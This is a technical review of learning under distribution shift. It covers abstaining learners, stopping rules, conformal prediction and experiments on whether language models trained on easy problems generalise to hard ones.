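One of the algorithms compares the moments of the training and test sets, which are the averages of features and of products of up to k features. If the moments differ noticeably, it abstains. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses its sign as the answer. If sum length were a feature, this algorithm would abstain on the addition test, because the average length is 3 digits in training and 5.5 in the test. Another algorithm estimates the true rule closely enough that only a small region of inputs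 remains in doubt, and accepts the test set if few of its inputs fall in that region. It can accept a test set whose distribution differs from the training set's, and it is also fast for rules given by a line or plane through the origin.

Klivans and colleagues show that certifying performance in this way can take far longer than learning without a shift. For monotone rules on d yes-or-no features, where adding a feature can never change the answer from yes to no, ordinary learning takes time of about 2^√d, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. Any learner that meets both conditions needs time exponential in d. With 100 features, ignoring constants, the first takes about a thousand steps and the second about 10³⁰. However, any class that has an efficient PQ learner also has an efficient learner that meets both conditions.

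Tests that compare moments can reject a test set because of a shift too small to matter. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives learners that avoid this by accepting whenever the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is at most of the order of ε. They look for a low-degree polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. Where its square is very large, nearly all the inputs must be outliers, so the algorithm removes that region and repeats the search. For rules such as decision trees and intersections of half-spaces, the same procedure gave the first PQ learners whose running time is polynomial in the number of features for a fixed ε.

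These running times rely on training inputs that follow a bell curve in every direction or consist of independent, evenly balanced yes-or-no features. Problems written in ordinary language have neither form. Even for suitable inputs, a tolerance on the order of ε is small compared with the shift from easy to hard problems. With ε = 1%, the addition test is far outside the range the learner must accept.

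### Stopping partway through a task

A model that works in steps can start on a problem and stop when it reaches something unfamiliar. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend Rejectron to this case with an algorithm called SeqRejectron. An expert demonstrates a task in a training environment, and the learner sees both the situations and the expert's actions. In the test environment, where actions may have different effects, it sees only the situations that the expert passes through. For fixed rules of behaviour, called deterministic policies, the algorithm works like this:

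1. Keep every candidate policy that reproduces all the demonstrated actions, and choose one as the base policy.
2. Using the unlabelled test runs, choose a small set of the other policies as validators. For any remaining policy, the validators should rarely miss the point where it first departs from the base policy.
3. Follow the base policy until a validator would act differently, then stop.

In column addition, a policy that adds every column and one that ignores everything beyond the fifth digit behave the same for the first five columns. They usually differ at the sixth, where the model would stop.

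The guarantee covers the rate of stopping in the training environment and the regret in the test environment, which is the extra cost the learner incurs before it stops, compared with the expert. With n runs from each environment and |Π| candidate policies including the expert's, both the stopping rate and the regret, as a share of the highest possible total cost, are at most

6·√(6k·ln|Π|/n), where k = ⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉

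with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is 46% with 100,000 runs and 4.6% with 10 million. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. Checking each step separately would require a number of runs that grows with the square of the length. The stopping rate in the test environment has the same kind of limit as before, the training rate plus the total variation distance between the situations the expert meets in the two environments.

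The experiments used a simplified version of the algorithm in simulated control tasks and video games, with 30 demonstrations each. When the policy stopped, the expert took over. The table shows how much of the gap between the base policy and the expert this closed.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Stopped in training environment | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
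| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| BipedalWalker | motors at 40% of torque | 1.6% | 51% |

Choosing validators carefully beat choosing them at random only in the pendulum task. Whether the validators could disagree at all mattered more. In the walking task, copies of the base policy trained on resampled data closed only 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree on test runs closed 51%. In one setting of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training situation, and the copies never stopped. The method also closed none of the gap when the walker was shoved once at the start, because the later situations looked like those in training.

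Another difficulty arises with written solutions, because the situation at each step includes everything written so far. Showing the learner an expert's situations on hard problems would therefore also reveal most of the expert's steps, and anyone who had such records would already have labelled hard problems.

### Prediction sets that contain every answer

Instead of abstaining, a model can return a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction constructs sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability 1 − α, such as 90%. It scores each labelled problem held out from training by how badly the model's prediction fits the right answer. For a 90% probability, the set for a new problem contains every answer whose score is no higher than roughly the 90th percentile of the held-out scores.

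Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to covariate shift by weighting each held-out score by its density ratio. In an experiment with noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, the prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. After a shift, the ordinary sets contained it 82.2% of the time and the weighted sets 90.8%.

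The theorem assumes overlap. The new problem x has an unknown score, so the procedure treats that score as infinite and gives it the weight

p = w(x) / (w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the held-out problems. If p exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. Outside the training support, w(x) is infinite in the limit, so p is 1 and this always happens. A set of every possible total for a ten-digit sum certainly contains the right one, but it amounts to abstaining.

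Thin overlap often has the same effect. When one held-out sum in a thousand is long, a long sum has a weight of 500. With 1,000 held-out sums and α = 10%, p is almost always above 10% for a long sum, so the set contains everything. With 10,000 held-out sums, p is about 5% and the set can be informative. If someone uses a finite estimate of the ratio for a problem outside the support, the procedure may return a small set, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

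In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) cap the weights and raise the target coverage to compensate. The coverage loss from capping is 1 minus the average capped weight, which they can estimate. This works if the loss is small. In the thin example, a cap of 50 leaves an average weight of 0.55, so the loss is 45 percentage points and no target below 100% could compensate for it.

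*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) instead drops test problems that the training data do not support, and guarantees coverage only for the rest. The user sets the minimum share of problems to keep. In the addition example, a minimum above one half would force the method to keep some long sums.

### Who takes the rejected problems

All these methods pass unfamiliar problems to someone else or leave them unanswered. Goel and colleagues list as a limitation that their results on handing over control assume an expert who can step in at any time at no cost. That may be reasonable when the expert is a driver in a car, but people train models on easy problems largely because they cannot label the hard ones reliably, and the rejected problems probably include many of those.

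Suppose the model answers half of a test with a 2% error rate and people answer the other half. If people get 40% of their half wrong, the rate that Hase and colleagues mention for specialised physics, the combined error rate is 1% + 20% = 21%. The model's guarantee still holds because people made the extra mistakes. For some of the problems the model rejects, a program can check the answers, so people can safely try several solutions. For the rest, nobody may be able to tell whether a person did better than the model would have.

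## What experiments on language models trained on easy problems show

Researchers can measure how well training on easy problems carries over to hard ones by testing models on hard problems that have known answers but were left out of training. Several studies have done this with language models, and their results seem to conflict. In some, easy training data was nearly as useful as hard data, but in others it barely helped or even did harm. The conclusions we can draw from either result about missing overlap between training and test problems depend on what the training data lacked and which models the researchers compared.

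### Three things that can be missing

Language models learn in at least two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of problems for a particular task. Hard problems can therefore be missing in three ways:

- **Missing labels.** The learner has the hard questions but not their answers.
- **Missing difficulty levels.** The fine-tuning set contains no hard questions, with or without answers.
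- **Missing pretraining exposure.** The pretraining text didn't contain such problems with their solutions either.

Most of the experiments below exclude hard problems only from the fine-tuning set, so the models may still have seen hard problems with solutions during pretraining.

Splitting problems by difficulty score guarantees only that the easy and hard problems' scores don't overlap. The problems may still share wording, topics and solution steps. For example, a third-grade and an eighth-grade science question may depend on the same fact about friction.

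*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of deductive reasoning, defines a generalization gap as accuracy on the trained difficulty levels minus accuracy on harder ones. A model that gets 90% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right has a gap of 30 points. But accuracy in the study generally fell with difficulty even before fine-tuning, so a gap can exist regardless of the training data. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by leaving out hard problems requires a second model trained on the same number of hard problems. If it also gets 60% of the hard test problems right, training on easy problems instead did not lower accuracy on hard ones. Comparing these results with those of a third model, without fine-tuning, shows whether the easy problems helped at all.

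### Easy examples that worked almost as well as hard ones

Hase and colleagues make all these comparisons. They report how much of the benefit of hard training data a model also gets from easy data:

share of gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

Each term is a model's accuracy on hard test problems after training on easy problems, hard problems or none. The share is 100% if easy data works as well as hard data and 0% if it works no better than no data.

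They adapted the model in three ways. They put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, trained a linear classifier on the model's internal features, and trained a small set of added parameters using QLoRA. The last two methods used 160 training problems. The table shows the results for Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt. ARC contains school science questions, the MMLU questions cover science, mathematics and computing, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts.

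| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test problems | Share of gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC | expert rating 1 | expert rating 3 | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC | thinking skill 1–2 | thinking skill 4–5 | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU | high school | college | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 72% | −21% to 165% |
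| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy data usually recovers 70% to 100% of the gap. The evidence is strong for ARC by grade level but much weaker for the last three rows, which have 333 to 603 hard test problems each. The StrategyQA interval includes zero benefit from easy examples. Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, but their p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are both 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

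Recovering a high share of the gap also does not imply a low error rate. Easy examples in the prompt recovered most of the gap on hard GSM8K problems, but the model still got more than 70% of them wrong. Even with hard examples, it got only 28.2% right, about 4 points more than with easy ones.

The results held for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they were weaker when the training problems were much easier than the test problems. When Hase and colleagues tested the model on college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Training on easy GSM8K problems with QLoRA also worked less well for hard problems.

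Easy labels had an advantage in two further experiments. When hard problems cost twice as much to label, spending the same budget on easy ones gave better accuracy on hard problems more often than not. On MMLU, easy data was also better if at least 10% of its labels were wrong and hard data had twice that error rate. Hard problems were available in this comparison, but their labels were less accurate.

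### What the examples taught the model

Ten high-school questions cannot teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues think the examples instead draw out knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, in a way that depends little on difficulty. To test whether the model might learn only the format of the answers, they wrote trivially simple questions in the same format and used them as examples. Accuracy on hard problems differed between these examples and real ones, so format alone didn't explain the results.

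The experiment therefore leaves some difficulty levels out of the examples, but the model may still have seen problems at those levels during pretraining. Hase and colleagues could not verify that the test questions were absent from the pretraining data. Another model they tried, Qwen-72B, seemed to have trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning. They recommend that future studies use private test sets or questions collected after the pretraining data.

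### Evaluators trained on easy mathematics

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, which withheld the solutions to levels 4 and 5 of MATH, distinguishes solving a problem from judging a proposed solution. It trained reward models, which score candidate solutions, on the easier levels and applied them to the harder ones. According to Kordi and colleagues, the study found that models fine-tuned to solve easy problems do not necessarily generalise to harder ones, but reward models can.

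If a model sometimes produces a correct solution, a good evaluator can pick it out from many attempts, like the program that checks paths through a maze. The evaluator's scores can also serve as rewards for further training.

Labels are missing in this case, but the evaluator can still succeed on hard problems only if they have some connection to the easy ones. For example, an algebraic mistake may look the same in a level-2 and a level-5 solution, but an evaluator trained on easy algebra might not recognise a gap in a proof about infinite sets.

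### Training on one tenth of the difficulty range

Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins by difficulty, using the estimates described earlier, which are based on the answers of thousands of language models. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. A bin contained about 1,200 problems for MMLU-Pro but only about 76 for MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about long stories.

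The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, it did well on nearby easy questions but quickly got worse in the harder half of the range. When the difference was large enough, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model without fine-tuning.

The size of the drop depended on the dataset and the model:

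- On ARC, accuracy hardly changed, whichever bin the model trained on.
- On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalised moderately well across bins, but the Llama models mostly did not.
- On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest problems made the model worse at easy ones.

The easy and hard bins come from the same dataset, so they may share topics, wording and steps. The MATH experiments used only problems from level 5, the hardest level by human rating, so even the "easy" bins contained competition problems that people find hard. Conversely, a third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball was in the hardest ARC bin. The split removes overlap in how often language models answer correctly, but it's unclear what other overlap it removes.

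Fine-tuning can also make models worse for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problems. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on MATH's own answers or solutions, every model did worse than it did without fine-tuning. They replaced the solutions with correct ones written by language models. A drop on hard problems could therefore be partly due to the style of the training solutions.

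### How the two findings can both be right

Hase and colleagues compare easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compare it with no fine-tuning. Suppose a model gets 40% of hard problems right without fine-tuning, 52% after easy training and 54% after hard training. Easy training has closed 86% of the gap between no fine-tuning and hard training. A second model that falls from 53% to 52% after easy training has got worse, although it ends up with the same accuracy as the first.

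The models did start from different levels of ability. Llama-2-70b is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. It got 4.8% of GSM8K right without examples and 56.2% with eight examples of mixed difficulty, so it already had a lot of ability to draw out. Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which have less to gain. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 88.4% on GSM8K before any further training.

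Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the measure of difficulty. Given the weak correlations they found, a set that people call easy can contain many problems that are hard for models, so training on it covers much of the range of difficulty. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one of Hase and colleagues' measures was also based on models, and easy data still recovered most of the gap. For that measure, they defined easy and hard as the easiest and hardest 30% of problems, which are closer together in difficulty than the easiest and hardest 10%.

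The training methods also differ. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's parameters, while Kordi and colleagues updated all of them over five passes through the training bin. Fine-tuning can therefore do more damage to the model's existing abilities.

Kordi and colleagues leave out results for models trained and tested on the same bin, because the training and test problems would be identical. They therefore have no score for a model trained on some of the hardest problems and tested on others. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the poor performance on hard problems came from training only on easy ones.

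### Harder instances, new combinations and new strategies

Generating problems gives researchers tighter control over what the fine-tuning set contains. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 problem generators with adjustable difficulty levels, in areas such as arithmetic, geometry and logic. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, and training made attempts with the right final answer more likely.

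They tested three kinds of change from the training problems. The first was a harder instance of the same problem, such as counting the rectangles inside a twelve-sided polygon after learning to count those inside an octagon. After training on difficulty levels 1 and 2, accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 61 percentage points at those levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the training levels and by 8 points on harder problems.

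These gains faded as the problems got harder. On the task of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, where the level depends on the length of the answer, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%, even when the training set covered levels 1 to 4. Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may not be able to take the model beyond its original abilities at that level.

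The second kind of change combined familiar skills in a new way. The model trained on two types of problem separately and then had to solve problems that required both. Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills to more than 69%, but accuracy on the combinations rose only slightly in most cases. It did not rise at all for problems that combine greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy on two other combinations rose by 7.5 and 15 points, but replacing either skill with a related one reduced these gains.

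The third kind of change required a new strategy. These problems looked like the training problems, but the familiar method failed on them or took far too long. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. One 10-point gain came from simple variants that the familiar method could still solve.

The results were different for matrix problems. Before training, the model got about 70% of the new-strategy problems right. Training on ordinary matrix problems raised accuracy on those by 56 points but lowered accuracy on the new-strategy problems by 30 points. The easy training made the model less likely to use the ability it needed, much of which it already had.

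Sun and colleagues also tested four stronger models whose training was not restricted to easy problems, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Accuracy fell from near 100% at the lowest levels to near zero at the highest. In about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses at level 1, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. On matrix problems, the share of its reasoning devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to below 40% as difficulty rose, and guesses replaced it. These results show that accuracy can collapse with difficulty for reasons other than fine-tuning on easy problems. They do not show where the limit lies today, because the models date from early 2025 and current ones are much better at mathematics.

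The generators guarantee that levels above the cut-off are absent from fine-tuning, while the wording stays much the same, but they can't remove similar problems from pretraining. Experiments with small transformers trained only on synthetic tasks avoid this difficulty. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), models trained within a narrow range of lengths and structures were almost perfect inside that range but did far worse outside it. New structures were harder for them than new lengths. Training the models to write out their reasoning almost always helped, which fits the earlier theory that small, familiar steps make long problems easier.

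### Training on one level of MATH

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on MATH problems from one difficulty level at a time. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated the problems by the kind of reasoning they required. Level 1 problems need one or two direct applications of a rule, and level 5 problems require reasoning from basic definitions and axioms. If the ratings are right, splitting the problems this way is more likely than splitting them by length to leave some kinds of solution step out of training.

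The next table shows accuracy on level 5 problems in a separate test set.

| Training level | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models trained on easy problems fail to generalise upwards, citing a 3B model that solved 97.5% of level 1 problems but only 32.5% of level 5 problems after training on level 1. But the easy training helped, since the model solved only 22.5% of level 5 problems without it. Hase and colleagues measure how much of the gain from training on hard problems training on easier ones recovers. By that measure, training on level 1 recovered 40% of the gain, level 2 recovered 50% and level 3 recovered 90%. The 7B model barely improved even when trained on level 5, so there was almost no gain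 to recover.

These scores are rough. They are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 test problems per level, so the 15-point difference between levels 1 and 5 for the 3B model amounts to about six problems. The researchers also picked the version of each model that did best on this same test set. The untrained 3B model got 43.5% of the level 5 training problems right, nearly twice its score on the test problems, so chance may not fully explain the difference between the two sets.

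### Changes in wording and topic

When problems are split by difficulty, the easy and hard ones may also be written differently. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* isolates the effect of this difference with planning problems, in which the model has to find the shortest time to finish a task when some steps can happen at once. Each problem is written as ordinary text, as a graph and as computer code, and all three versions need the same procedure. The training and test sets contain a similar mix of difficulty.

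Training on graphs or code gave high accuracy on problems in the same form but did not reliably carry over to text. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to find the longest path through a graph, but when the same information came as text, it added up the times of all the steps. Training first on graphs and then on text gave 78.2% accuracy on text problems, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on text alone. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when the text problems were in African American Vernacular English, although the plans and the steps needed to solve them had not changed.

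The same study compares these results with training on easy problems and finds that easy data alone can improve performance on harder problems in the same representation. Models had more trouble when the representation changed and they had seen no examples of the new one. A model can therefore fail on a familiar procedure because of how the problem is written, or succeed on a harder problem because the wording is familiar.

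Chen and colleagues found a similar effect of topic and wording. They trained models on 2,000 mathematics problems that a text-comparison model had placed close together, then tested them on five groups of problems at increasing distances from the training problems. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the nearest group but lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3B model gained 2.25 points on the nearest and lost 3.75 on the farthest. If hard problems also cover different topics from easy ones, a drop like this can look like an effect of difficulty.

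### A teacher can replace hard problems

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that a lack of hard problems matters less when supervision is better. It studies on-policy distillation, a method that needs no correct answers. A student model writes its own solution, and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, evaluates every token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise.

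One study compared three training sets of 25,000 mathematics problems. One set had easy problems, which the teacher model solved in all four attempts, another had hard problems, which it solved in none of four, and the third was a random sample. Student models reached nearly the same accuracy on six mathematics tests whichever set they trained on. Even training on grade-school problems from GSM8K gave more than 80% of the improvement that the random set gave.

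Choosing problems by the student's ability made little difference either. In one pair of models, the student averaged 41.4% on the tests whether it trained only on problems it could already solve or only on problems it could not.

The easy problems in these experiments give the student more information than correct answers alone would. Many of the teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning on hard math problems, and the probabilities they assign to tokens can pass some of what they learned to the student. The student can therefore benefit from hard problems that were never in its own training set. Someone with only easy labels and no stronger model can't expect the same result.

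Students also learned more from teachers that shared their base model. After training only on short English problems, these students improved on Chinese problems and on long chains of problems. A stronger teacher from a different base model produced a weaker student and almost no gain on the long chains.

### What success and failure reveal about overlap

If a model trained on easy problems does well on hard problems of a kind missing from the easy data, something besides the easy labels must have led it to the right rule. The model's features may have grouped hard problems with easy ones that have the same answers, the hard and easy problems may have been solved by the same steps, or the pretraining text may have contained similar problems. Accuracy alone does not show which of these was responsible, so success on one task is weak evidence about another.

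A test by Chen and colleagues suggests that their model relies heavily on rules learned in pretraining. They rewrote MATH problems to include a false rule that the model had to follow, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Their trained 7B model solved 74.8% of the ordinary problems and 41.2% of the rewritten ones. In the examples they examined, the model ignored the stated rule and used the standard one. Knowing the standard rule helps with hard problems that follow it, however few of them appear in fine-tuning, but hurts when the rule changes.

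Failure is also hard to interpret, because models can fail even with complete overlap. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH in several ways and measured its accuracy on the standard test set.

| Further training | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| Imitating answers to the training problems | 23.6% |
| Imitating worked solutions to the training problems | 42.0% |
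| Imitation training on the test problems themselves | 64.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on the training problems | 74.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the test problems themselves | 74.0% |

The standard training and test sets cover the same difficulty levels, so missing levels can't explain the drop from 68.8% to 23.6%. Even after imitation training on the exact test problems, the model was less accurate than with no training. A researcher who saw a similar drop after training only on easy problems might have been tempted to blame the missing hard ones.

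Reinforcement learning did better, but the model still got 26% of the test problems wrong after training on those same problems. In this method, the model learns by comparing the rewards for several attempts at a problem. If every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns almost nothing about how to solve it, even though the training set includes a correct answer to check against.

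An experiment can show that a lack of hard training problems caused a failure if one model does well on new hard problems after training on other hard ones, and a second model does badly after the same amount of training on easy ones. Both training sets should have the same wording and topics. Chen and colleagues' 3B model comes closest, scoring 47.5% after training on level 5 problems and 32.5% after training on level 1. Even a clear difference would apply only to that model and training method, because a model trained with another method might learn more from the same easy problems.
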